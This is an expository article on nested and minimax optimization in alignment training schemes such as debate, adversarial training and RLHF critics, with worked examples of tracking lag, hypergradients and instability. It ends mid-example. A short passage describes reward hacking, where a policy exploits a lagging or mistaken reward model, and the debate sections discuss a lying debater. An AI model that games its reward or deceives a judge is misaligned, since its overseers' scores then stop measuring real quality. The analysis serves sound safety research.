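# When alternating gradient updates lose track of the inner optimum in adversarial alignment training

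## Nested objectives and the updates that replace them

In bilevel, or nested, optimization, one optimization problem contains another. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied the classic case, in which a leading firm must commit to a decision while anticipating the best reply of a rival that will observe it. Many machine learning problems have this structure. A classifier meant to withstand tampered images has to do well against the most damaging tampering available. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Several proposals for aligning AI systems with human intentions also have this structure, including debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

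In each case, the definition of success assumes that the opponent has reached its best response, which rarely happens in training. The two models usually take small gradient steps, in turn or together, and the people running the training assume that the responding model stays close to its best response throughout. If it doesn't, the first model may have learned only to beat an opponent that hadn't fully adapted to it, and its training scores may still look normal.

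### Outer and inner players

Let $x$ stand for the parameters chosen first and $y$ for the parameters that respond to them. The outer player $x$ has a loss $f(x,y)$ and the inner player $y$ has a loss $g(x,y)$, and each player tries to make its own loss small. The best response, or inner optimum, is the $y$ that is best for the inner player while $x$ stays fixed:

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y g(x,y).$$

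The value function is the outer loss once the inner player has fully responded, $F(x) = f(x, y^*(x))$. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (Lee, Kwon and Kwon, 2026) treats the zero-sum, or minimax, problem as the special case where the inner loss is $g = -f$, so one player's gain is the other's loss and $F(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$. The tracking error is the distance from the current $y$ to $y^*(x)$. In a zero-sum game, this error makes the current loss $f(x,y)$ understate $F(x)$. The difference, $F(x) - f(x,y)$, is the exploitability, which is how much the outer player's loss would rise if a best-responding opponent replaced the current one.

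Two notions of a solution are in use. At a Nash equilibrium neither player gains by changing alone, which for a zero-sum game Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, write as

$$f(x^*,y) \le f(x^*,y^*) \le f(x,y^*) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outer player chooses $x$ to minimize $\max_{y'} f(x,y')$, so it compares its options after the inner player has responded to each one. If $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, the order of play does not affect the value of the game, but neural networks seldom produce such functions. For $f = \sin(x+y)$, an example from Jin and colleagues, there is no Nash equilibrium in which each player makes a single fixed choice, because whoever moves second can always force the value it prefers, $-1$ for the outer player and $+1$ for the inner player. A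 Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever $f$ is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets.

Jin and colleagues argue that adversarial training and GANs, as usually formulated, are sequential games, so Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for them. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) adds the practical argument that the goal in most modern applications is to minimize the max-function $F$. That seems right for safety work too, because attackers respond to the model a developer has released, and $F(x)$ measures how that model fares after they respond.

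For another function from Jin and colleagues, $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, the outer player's optimum depends on the inner player's ability to respond. The best response is $y^*(x) = 5x/2$, which gives $F(x) = 21x^2/4$, so the outer player minimizes its loss at $x = 0$. But the origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because with $y$ frozen at 0 the outer loss is $-x^2$, which the outer player can reduce by moving in either direction.

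### Four training schemes in this notation

| Scheme | Outer player $x$ | Inner player $y$ | What $y$ optimizes | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One debater | Its opponent | The judge's verdict | Yes |
| Adversarial training | The model under attack | The attack on each input | The model's loss, upwards | Yes |
| Learned critic or reward model | The policy | The critic | Fit to judgments of the policy's current outputs | Usually not |
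| Regularizer with an inner training run | The model's weights | The weights after further training | The loss of the further training | Depends on the penalty |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent maximizes its probability of winning, so $f(x,y)$ is the probability that the judge rules against $x$, and $g$ is $-f$ up to a constant. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs the same way, with a formal verifier as judge. The turns within a single debate are separate from the order of optimization, because $y^*(x)$ is the best whole debating policy against the policy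 $x$.

The case for debate rests on a claim about best responses, namely that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, a lying debater $x$ has a bad $F(x)$ because some opponent would expose it, but it may not meet that opponent during training. Irving and colleagues suggested self-play, with the same weights on both sides, and hoped that gradient descent would find approximate Nash equilibria. Shared weights keep the debaters equally strong, but a copy of $x$ can be far from a best response because it has the same blind spots as $x$.

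Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because nobody is lying, after which one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They thought a pool of past opponents might break such cycles, but they had no guarantee that it would. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used a pool, and its successors did not. In their one machine-learning experiment, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. A tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations per move chose the pixels. Neither debater was learning, so neither could fall behind, and the experiment could not show whether training would cycle or converge.

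Adversarial training is the simplest of the four. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as minimizing, over the classifier's weights $x$, the average of $\max_{\delta \in S} L(x, u+\delta, \ell)$, where $u$ is an image, $\ell$ its correct label, $L$ the classifier's loss, and $S$ the set of permitted perturbations, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small $\varepsilon$. The inner player is a perturbation $\delta$ for each image, with no second network.

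For a learned critic, $g$ is the critic's error in predicting human judgments of the current policy's outputs, and $f$ is the critic's score with the sign reversed. The best response is a critic that has fully adapted to the current policy. GANs have a similar structure, and *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) lists the generator as outer and the discriminator as inner. Some work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward model learned from human preferences, reverses the assignment. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) and *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) make the reward parameters outer and the policy inner. Their $F$ measures how well a reward function predicts human preferences once a policy has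 fully optimized it. When the policy is outer, $F$ measures how a policy scores with a critic that has fully adapted to it. Both problems are legitimate, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

The regularizer is the least familiar case. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights may want harmful fine-tuning of them to fail. During training, the developer can carry out such fine-tuning as an inner run that starts from $x$ and ends at $y$, and add a penalty to the outer loss that grows with the success of $y$ at the harmful task. Meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt to a new task with brief further training, has the same form but the opposite aim, and Vicol and colleagues list network weights at both of its levels. If $x$ only sets the starting point of the inner run, and the run continues to a unique global optimum, then $x$ does not affect where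 it ends. The definition of "best response" therefore has to specify a particular run, including its number of steps and learning rate, and $y^*(x)$ is the endpoint of that run.

### Three algorithms

Nested optimization follows the definition literally.

```
NESTED
repeat:
    y ← starting point
    until y stops improving:   y ← y − β ∇_y g(x, y)
    x ← x − α ∇F(x)            (computed at this y)
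```

Alternating updates cut the inner loop to $k$ steps, often one, and carry $y$ over from one round to the next.

```
ALTERNATING
repeat:
    k times:   y ← y − β ∇_y g(x, y)
    x ← x − α ∇_x f(x, y)
```

Simultaneous updates compute both gradients before either player moves.

```
SIMULTANEOUS
repeat:
    u ← ∇_x f(x, y)
    v ← ∇_y g(x, y)
    x ← x − α u
    y ← y − β v
```

Hardly anyone runs the nested version on large models because it takes too much computation. If the outer player needs 10,000 steps and each inner problem needs another 10,000, nested optimization takes 100 million inner steps, while alternating updates with $k = 1$ take 10,000. Adversarial training on images can use something close to the nested algorithm because the inner player is so small. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 gradient steps per attack on handwritten digits and 7 on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs,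 starting each attack from a new random perturbation. Even with 7 steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. When $y$ is a language model, the inner loop is a complete training run, and when $y$ is a reward model, it may also need new human labels for every outer step.

Vicol and colleagues distinguish a cold start, which resets the inner parameters before each outer step, from a warm start, which continues from their last values. They describe the warm start as more tractable and widely used, and the two can lead to different solutions. With a warm start, how well the inner player tracks its optimum depends on the timescale separation, which is the inner player's learning speed relative to the outer player's, roughly $k\beta/\alpha$ here. The separation needed depends on the curvature of the inner problem.

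### Danskin's theorem and the hypergradient

Alternating and simultaneous updates both move the outer player along $\nabla_x f(x,y)$, which treats $y$ as a constant. But $y^*(x)$ changes with $x$, so this may not be the gradient of $F$ even when the inner player is exactly at its optimum, $y = y^*(x)$.

For zero-sum problems Danskin's theorem settles it. Suppose that the inner player chooses from a compact set, that $f$ is differentiable in $x$ with a gradient continuous in both arguments, and that the best response at $x$ is unique. Then the slope of the value function equals the slope of $f$ with the opponent frozen at its best response:

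$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y)\big|_{y = y^*(x)}.$$

When the best response varies smoothly and lies in the interior of its set, a small change in $x$ shifts it a little, but $f$ is flat in $y$ at a maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect on $f$. In the quadratic example, $\nabla_x f = -2x + 5y$, and substituting $y = 5x/2$ gives $21x/2$, which is $F'(x)$.

When the best response is not unique, the theorem gives only directional derivatives. The rate of change of $F$ in direction $h$ is the largest value of $h^\top \nabla_x f(x,y)$ over all the tied responses. Mądry and colleagues inferred, as a corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any one optimal attack lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes the corollary with a counterexample in which the step raises that loss at every learning rate. This can happen with just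 two attacks. Suppose their losses are $x_1 + x_2$ and $-2x_1 + x_2$, which tie at the origin. A step of size $t$ against the first gradient leads to $(-t,-t)$, where the first attack's loss is $-2t$ and the second's is $+t$. The worst-case loss rises from $0$ to $t$, although a step to $(0,-t)$ would have lowered both losses.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, since the loss has kinks and their attack finds only approximate maxima, so they relied on experiments. When they started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training. These results are good evidence that gradient-based attacks reach about as high a loss as such attacks can, but poor evidence that the maximum is unique. If anything, they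 suggest it is not, because the maxima lay far apart and had nearly equal losses. This problem can be partly avoided in reinforcement learning, where Shen and colleagues show that having several optimal policies is harmless if they all give the same gradient, and that a strongly convex penalty on the policy makes the optimal policy unique.

Outside zero-sum problems the frozen gradient is generally wrong even when the best response is unique. The correct one is the hypergradient, the gradient of $F$ with the inner player's response included. *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming* (2018) derives it in two steps. At an inner optimum $\nabla_y g(x, y^*(x)) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives the rate at which the best response moves, and the chain rule then yields

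$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_x f - \nabla^2_{xy} g \, \left(\nabla^2_{yy} g\right)^{-1} \nabla_y f \quad \text{at } y = y^*(x).$$

The first term is the gradient that the low-compute algorithms use. The extra term combines how sensitive the outer loss is to $y$ with how $y^*$ moves as $x$ changes. If $g = -f$, then $\nabla_y f$ is zero at an interior optimum and the extra term vanishes, which agrees with Danskin's theorem.

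Sometimes the extra term is the entire gradient of $F$. Take $f = \tfrac12 (y-1)^2$ and $g = \tfrac12 (y-x)^2$. The inner player minimizes $g$ by setting $y = x$, so $y^*(x) = x$ and $F(x) = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2$, which has its minimum at $x = 1$. But $x$ does not appear in $f$, so $\nabla_x f = 0$ and the outer player never moves, however well the inner player minimizes $g$. The fine-tuning penalty has the same form because it depends on $x$ only through the endpoint of the inner run.

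Computing the extra term exactly requires solving the inner problem and then a linear system in $\nabla^2_{yy} g$, a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries for a network of a billion parameters. Vicol and colleagues describe two common approximations. One differentiates back through the steps of the inner optimization, and the other replaces the inverse matrix with the first few terms of a series. Both add computation, and many training pipelines drop the term.

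### Three faults with one symptom

A nested scheme can produce a poor model even when the training loss falls. This can happen for any of three reasons, each with its own remedy.

The inner player may be far from its optimum. In the quadratic example at $x = 1$, the best response is 2.5 and the true gradient is 10.5. If the inner player has only reached 0.4, the computed gradient is zero and training stalls. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same stall when an attack is not optimal. Below 0.4, the gradient changes sign, so the outer player moves away from its own optimum while its recorded loss improves. Taking more inner steps corrects this problem.

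They do not correct a wrong outer gradient. In that case the inner player is at its optimum, but the update omits the extra term or follows one of several tied responses. Chakraborty and colleagues find this fault in standard RLHF, which fits the reward model to data from the current policy without accounting for how changing the reward would change the policy and so the data. After restoring the missing terms, they report improvements of up to 63% in the number of samples needed on simulated robot-control tasks. This result is encouraging, but their method assumes a well-curved inner problem, and Shen and colleagues object that the return in reinforcement learning lacks that property.

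Finally, both players can play optimally under a judge or a loss that measures the wrong thing. The digit experiment is an unusually clear example because the search put both debaters close to optimal play. With six pixels revealed, and the liar committed in advance to one false label, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspected the cause was the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant that even a stronger honest player could not show that part of an 8 was missing. Adversarial training may have a similar problem. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) trace the method's disappointing robustness to the surrogate loss used in place of actual classification errors.

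Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score from a reward model without improving the quality the score should measure. It can come from a lagging inner player or a faulty judge. If the reward model was trained on last month's outputs, its training data may not include the policy's new trick, and refitting it on fresh human labels would lower the score. If the labelers also fall for the trick, refitting will train the reward model to score it highly.

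## How fast the inner player must learn to keep up

Refitting a lagging reward model helps only if the refitting keeps pace with the policy. The same is true of any inner player under alternating updates, because each outer step moves the inner player's best response. How far behind the inner player settles depends on a few quantities, which can be calculated exactly in simple problems.

### The lag behind a moving target

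Suppose that every outer step moves the best response by a distance $d$, always in the same direction, and that every inner step multiplies the remaining distance by some $r < 1$. Let $e$ be the tracking error just after the inner player has finished its $k$ steps. The outer player moves, which raises the error to $e + d$, and the next $k$ inner steps shrink it to $r^k(e+d)$. In the steady state this equals $e$ again, so

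$$e = r^k(e+d), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad e = \frac{d\,r^k}{1-r^k}.$$

With $d = 0.01$ and $r = 0.9$, the error is 0.09 for $k=1$, nine times the distance the target moves in one step, and about 0.014 for $k=5$. The error never reaches zero while the target keeps moving, but it is proportional to $d$, so it shrinks if the outer player slows down.

The value of $r$ depends on the curvature of the inner problem. If the inner loss is quadratic with curvature $\mu$, a gradient step with learning rate $\beta$ gives $r = 1-\beta\mu$. A developer cannot raise $\beta$ freely, because the inner player diverges once $\beta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the curvatures range from 1 to 1,000 and $\beta = 0.001$, then $r$ is 0.999 in the flattest direction, and the same $d = 0.01$ produces an error of about 10 for $k=1$ and 2 for $k=5$.

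A rough calculation for a zero-sum game shows what this does to the outer player. Let $L$ be the most that the outer gradient $\nabla_x f$ can change per unit change in $y$. The best response then moves by at most $L/\mu$ per unit change in $x$, so an outer step of length $\alpha\|\nabla F\|$ gives $d \approx \alpha (L/\mu)\|\nabla F\|$. For $k=1$ and small $\beta\mu$ the lag is about $d/(\beta\mu)$, and a lag of that size changes the outer gradient by up to $L$ times as much:

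$$\text{error in the outer gradient} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(\frac{L}{\mu}\right)^2 \|\nabla F\|.$$

The error is smaller than the gradient when the timescale separation $\beta/\alpha$ exceeds $(L/\mu)^2$. The ratio $L/\mu$ is squared because weak curvature both makes the best response move further and slows the inner player's approach to it.

### An easy problem that alternating updates can fail

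Let $x$ minimize and $y$ maximize

$$f(x,y) = -1.5x^2 + 2xy - 0.5y^2.$$

The best response is $y^*(x) = 2x$, which gives $F(x) = 0.5x^2$. Nested optimization solves this easily because it amounts to gradient descent on a parabola.

For the coupled updates, let both learning rates shrink towards zero while their ratio $\tau = \beta/\alpha$ stays fixed. The steps then merge into a continuous flow in which $x$ moves at rate $-\nabla_x f = 3x - 2y$ and $y$ at rate $\tau\nabla_y f = \tau(2x-y)$:

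$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ 2\tau & -\tau \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear flow in two variables converges to the origin from every starting point exactly when its matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is $3-\tau$, and the determinant is $-3\tau + 4\tau = \tau$, which is always positive. So the flow is stable only if $\tau > 3$. The 3 comes from the curvature of the outer player's loss. With $y$ fixed, moving $x$ away from the origin lowers that loss, so the inner player must respond fast enough that moving away no longer lowers it.

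At $\tau = 1$ the trace is 2 and the determinant is 1, so both eigenvalues equal 1 and the players diverge. If they start at $x=1$, $y=2$, where the inner player is at its best response, then $x = e^t(1-2t)$ and $y = e^t(2-2t)$.

| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Recorded loss $f(x,y)$ | Value function $F(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.65 | −1.36 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.72 | 0 | −11.1 | 3.69 |
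| 2 | −22.2 | −14.8 | −191 | 246 |

The outer player passes through its optimum at time 0.5 because the inner player is still responding to an earlier $x$. The worst-case loss climbs from 0 to 246, but the recorded loss falls throughout the run, so someone watching only the training curve would see steady progress.

At $\tau = 4$ the trace is −1 and the determinant is 4. The eigenvalues are $-0.5 \pm 1.94i$, so the players spiral inwards, and each revolution reduces their distance from the origin by about 80%. At $\tau = 3$ they would circle the origin forever, and from $\tau = 9$ upwards they approach it without spiralling.

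Real updates take steps of finite size, which shifts the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, simultaneous updates of this example need a ratio above 3.33, while alternating updates with the inner player moving first still need a ratio above 2.31. If both learning rates are 0.1, the inner player needs at least three steps per outer step. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove a more general advantage for alternating updates. They assume that $f$ curves upwards in $x$ and downwards in $y$ everywhere, which the example does not, and compare the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. The number of steps depends on $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$, which compare the largest and smallest curvature for each player, and $\kappa_{xy}$, which measures how strongly the players affect each other. It grows as $\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}^2$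 for simultaneous updates and at most as $\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y})$ for alternating ones. If all three condition numbers are 100, these expressions equal 10,200 and 2,200, ignoring constant factors.

### A ratio that is always enough

Lee, Kwon and Kwon turn the rough calculation into a theorem. They assume that $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, for every $x$. Their first step bounds the error in the outer gradient by something a developer could measure:

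$$\|\nabla_x f(x,y) - \nabla F(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{L}{\mu}\,\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|.$$

Strong concavity means that the distance from $y$ to the best response is at most the size of the inner gradient divided by $\mu$. Moving $y$ by that distance changes the outer gradient by at most $L$ times the distance, so the error in the outer gradient is at most $L/\mu$ times the size of the inner gradient. In the example, $L = 2$ and $\mu = 1$. The inner gradient has size $|y-2x|$ and the error in the outer gradient is $2|y-2x|$, so the bound holds with equality.

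They then follow a single combined quantity, the value function plus half the exploitability, and show that it keeps falling if

$$\tau \;\ge\; \frac54\left(\frac{L}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

The squared gradient of $F$, averaged over a run of length $T$, therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. If the ratio is strictly above the threshold, the average squared tracking error shrinks at the same rate.

The theorem requires a ratio of 5 in the example, but the exact threshold is 3. Part of this gap exists because the theorem must hold for every function with the same $L$ and $\mu$. Replacing the coefficient −1.5 with one closer to −2 keeps both constants the same and moves the exact threshold towards 4. The proof also requires the combined quantity to fall at every moment, which is a stricter condition than convergence. In the example, this quantity can rise for a while at ratios between 3 and 4.5,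 even though the players still reach the origin. A sufficient ratio within a factor of two of the exact threshold is good for a general theorem, but $L$ and $\mu$ are hard to know in practice.

Halving the inner curvature to 0.5 quadruples the sufficient ratio, from 5 to 20, and doubles the exact one, from 3 to 6. Penalizing large values of $y$, as weight decay does for a network, adds curvature, but it also weakens the adversary, which is partly why the adversary becomes easier to keep up to date. Subtracting $\tfrac{\rho}{2}y^2$ from $f$ lowers the example's trace condition from $\tau > 3$ to $\tau > 3/(1+\rho)$. The value function becomes $\left(-1.5 + \tfrac{2}{1+\rho}\right)x^2$, which is concave once $\rho$ exceeds 1/3, and the outer player then diverges even if the inner player responds perfectly.

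Lee, Kwon and Kwon used data cleaning, a standard bilevel benchmark, to test the effect of curvature. They corrupted 30% of the training labels in two small datasets, the full Wine dataset and 80 examples from Digits. The outer player chose a weight for each training example, the inner player fitted a logistic classifier to the weighted examples, and the outer loss was the classifier's error on clean validation data. Because this problem is not zero-sum, they used a penalty method with two inner variables, each with its own learning speed and threshold. The thresholds were $C^2/2$ and $2C^2$, where $C$ is the ratio of the estimated sensitivity to the estimated curvature. They tried a grid of speeds, and the average outer gradients were smallest where both speeds exceeded their thresholds.

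They then cut the classifier's regularization from 0.05 to 0.02, which weakened the inner curvature by a factor of about 2.5. In theory, the thresholds should rise by a factor of $2.5^2 = 6.25$, and they report factors of 5.8 to 6.0. These factors seem to come from estimating $C$ again and squaring it, rather than from locating the boundary independently on the grid, which makes the agreement weaker confirmation of the theory. The grid results are better evidence that the predicted region is a good place to train, at least for a regularized logistic classifier, whose loss has the curvature the theorem assumes.

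Their analysis also distinguishes reaching a good solution from imitating nested optimization. Their bound requires inner speeds that grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ to keep the outer player within $\varepsilon$ of the path that exact hypergradient descent would take. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the bound also worsens exponentially with the length of the run, unless $F$ is strongly convex. When $F$ has several minima, a scheme that satisfies the stability condition may therefore reach a different minimum than the nested algorithm does.

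### Noisy gradients and shrinking steps

Everything so far assumes exact gradients. Training uses gradients from small samples of data, and this noise limits how fast the inner player can usefully learn. Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, analyze a method in which the inner player takes one noisy gradient step of size $\beta$ and the outer player then takes one noisy hypergradient step of size $\alpha$. Their recursion for the expected squared tracking error $E$ has three parts:

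$$E_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{\beta\mu}{2}\right)E_{\text{old}} \;+\; \beta^2\sigma^2 \;+\; \frac{2}{\beta\mu}\,d^2.$$

The first is the inner player's progress, the second the noise in its gradient, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the third the movement of its target. Solving for the steady state gives a bound of

$$E \;\approx\; \frac{2\beta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \left(\frac{2d}{\beta\mu}\right)^2.$$

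The second term is the square of the lag from before, up to a factor of 2. Raising $\beta$ reduces the lag but amplifies the noise, so no fixed pair of learning rates removes both. Both rates have to shrink during training, and $\alpha$ has to shrink faster. Since $d$ is proportional to $\alpha$, the two terms fall at the same speed when $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta^{3/2}$, and all three of Hong and colleagues' schedules for $N$ total steps have this form.

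| Shape of $F$ | Outer step $\alpha$ | Inner step $\beta$ | Outer error | Squared tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $N^{-1}$ | $N^{-2/3}$ | $N^{-2/3}$ (squared distance to the optimum) | $N^{-2/3}$ |
| Convex | $N^{-3/4}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/4}$ (excess value of $F$) | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Not convex | $N^{-3/5}$ | $N^{-2/5}$ | $N^{-2/5}$ (squared distance from near-stationarity) | $N^{-2/5}$ |

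In the strongly convex case the step sizes shrink as training proceeds, and in the others they are constants set in advance based on $N$. In the non-convex row, which is the relevant one for neural networks, cutting the squared tracking error tenfold takes about 300 times as many steps. Even at this slow rate, alternating updates can take fewer steps than nesting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a squared gradient of 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps for each player, compared with a million inner and 10,000 outer steps for the double loop in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*.

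Their application to actor-critic reinforcement learning comes closest to training a policy against a learned critic. The policy, or actor, is the outer player, and the critic is the inner player, which learns to predict the total future reward of the policy's actions. With step sizes of order $N^{-1/2}$ for the critic and $N^{-3/4}$ for the policy, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations. The critic's squared tracking error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$.

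That theorem requires a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features and can represent the value of every possible policy exactly. The features must also remain informative under whatever policy is in use, and the states that policies visit must overlap enough with those the optimal policy visits. Tabular problems, which have a separate entry for every state and action, meet the representation requirement, but a critic built from a language model is not guaranteed to. If it can't represent the value of the current policy, some error remains even after it has fully converged, however slowly the policy changes.

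Hong and colleagues also ran a data-cleaning experiment on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, corrupting each of 50,000 training labels with probability 0.4. The inner model was again a regularized logistic classifier. Averaged over three runs, their method outperformed three alternatives for the same number of samples. The outer player in the general method follows an estimate of the full hypergradient, including the term that many pipelines drop, so the rates in the table do not cover a non-zero-sum scheme whose outer player treats $y$ as a constant.

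### Which points training can settle at

Without strong concavity everywhere, the most that theory offers is a description of the points at which coupled updates can come to rest. Jin and colleagues define a local minimax point as one where $y$ is a local maximum of $f$ for the given $x$, and $x$ is a local minimum of the value function that results when the inner player may respond only within a small neighborhood. Let $A$ and $D$ be the matrices of second derivatives of $f$ in $x$ alone and in $y$ alone, and $B$ the matrix of mixed ones. A point where both gradients vanish is a strict local minimax point if

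$$D \prec 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A - B D^{-1} B^\top \succ 0,$$

where $\prec 0$ and $\succ 0$ mean that the curvature is negative, or positive, in every direction. The second expression is the curvature of the local value function. In the quadratic example it is $-3 - 2\cdot(-1)\cdot 2 = 1$, so the origin qualifies. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the curvature in $x$ with $y$ frozen is −3.

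Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio of inner to outer learning rate, but a strict local minimax point may be stable only if the inner player learns fast enough. Jin and colleagues prove that for any fixed ratio, some function has a strict local minimax point that is unstable under the gradient flow. As the ratio tends to infinity, the stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly where the inner curvature is zero in some direction.

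In practice, the ratio of the learning rates must be finite. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria with a Finite Timescale Separation* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) shows that a finite ratio is enough for any given point. If the relevant curvatures are non-zero, a point where both gradients vanish is stable at all ratios above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other such point that is stable at equal learning rates becomes unstable above its own finite threshold. This is compatible with the result of Jin and colleagues because $\tau^*$ depends on the function and the point. In the quadratic example, $\tau^* = 3$. Replacing $-1.5x^2 + 2xy$ with $-150x^2 + 20xy$ keeps the origin a strict local minimax point but raises $\tau^*$ to 300.

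The bad resting points deserve as much attention as the good ones. One half of an example from Fiez and Ratliff, after rescaling, is

$$f(x,y) = x^2 + 2xy + 0.5y^2.$$

At the origin, the inner player is playing its worst response, since with $x = 0$ it could raise $f$ by moving in either direction. The origin is still stable whenever the ratio is below 2, because the matrix of the flow has trace $\tau - 2$ and determinant $2\tau$. When $y$ drifts up, $x$ moves down quickly enough to reverse the inner player's gradient and pull $y$ back. The outer player is now responding to the inner player, so training has solved the game with the order of play reversed. The run looks finished because both gradients are zero and both losses are steady, but a best-responding attacker would still find plenty to exploit.

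Fiez and Ratliff also give a procedure for calculating $\tau^*$. For two variables, it reduces to the trace test above. In general, it requires finding the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix with $n_x n_y$ rows, where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of parameters of the two players. For two networks of a billion parameters each, the matrix has $10^{18}$ rows. The calculation also needs the resting point as an input.

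Local stability leaves two other gaps. First, the outer player's true optimum may not be a resting point. For $f = 0.2xy - \cos y$ on a suitable bounded range, Jin and colleagues show that the best choice is $x=0$, where the responses $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$ tie. The outer gradient there is $0.2y$, about $0.63$ or $-0.63$, so gradient updates can't converge to the optimum. Second, the methods may miss valid solutions where the inner curvature is zero in some direction. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that gradient descent-ascent avoids some local minimax points that are not strict, and studies a remedy, the extragradient method, which takes each step using gradients from a look-ahead point.

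### The assumptions that large networks break

Strong curvature is the first assumption to fail. In a network with the common ReLU activation, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. Unless weight decay or some other penalty makes the training loss depend on this factor, the loss is flat as the factor varies, so the optimum is not unique, $\mu = 0$, and the sufficient ratio $(5/4)(L/\mu)^2$ is infinite.

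This kind of flatness is probably harmless, because networks with identical outputs give the outer player identical gradients. Lee, Kwon and Kwon partly cover it with a version of their result that replaces strong curvature with an error bound, which only requires the distance from $y$ to the nearest optimum to be at most $\kappa$ times the norm of the inner gradient. The constant $\kappa$ then replaces $1/\mu$ in the threshold. They still assume that the inner problem is convex and the value function is differentiable, but neither holds in general for a neural network. Tied optima that give the outer player different gradients are a more serious problem, which arises especially with warm starts.

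The assumption of exact gradients is the easiest to relax, as Hong and colleagues do, provided that the inner gradients are correct on average. Stale data violates that condition. If a critic trains on outputs that the policy produced $m$ steps ago, then even if it fits them perfectly, it only reaches the best response to the old policy. If the best response moves 0.01 per step and the data is 100 steps old, this can add as much as 1.0 to the tracking error, and a faster inner learning rate does not reduce it. Many large models also train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, so there is no single ratio $\beta/\alpha$ to compare with a threshold.

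One result from Jin and colleagues requires neither strong curvature nor a unique optimum. It assumes that at every outer step the inner player comes within $\varepsilon$ of its global maximum, so that the exploitability is never more than $\varepsilon$. For a smooth $f$, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of $F$ is then at most $4\ell\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, where $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradients of $f$ can change. Strong concavity makes the assumption easier to check, because a small inner gradient then implies that the inner player is near its best response. For a neural network, a small gradient may only mean that the inner player has reached a local maximum or a plateau, with a far stronger response elsewhere.

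## Cycling in simple games and in generative adversarial networks

Without inner curvature, no finite speed ratio is guaranteed to be enough, and the players can cycle indefinitely. A two-parameter game shows this exactly, and GANs show how much of it also happens in real networks.

### The game f = xy

Let $x$ minimize and $y$ maximize $f(x,y) = xy$, each with a learning rate of 0.1. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, which is a Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous updates are

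$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + 0.1x.$$

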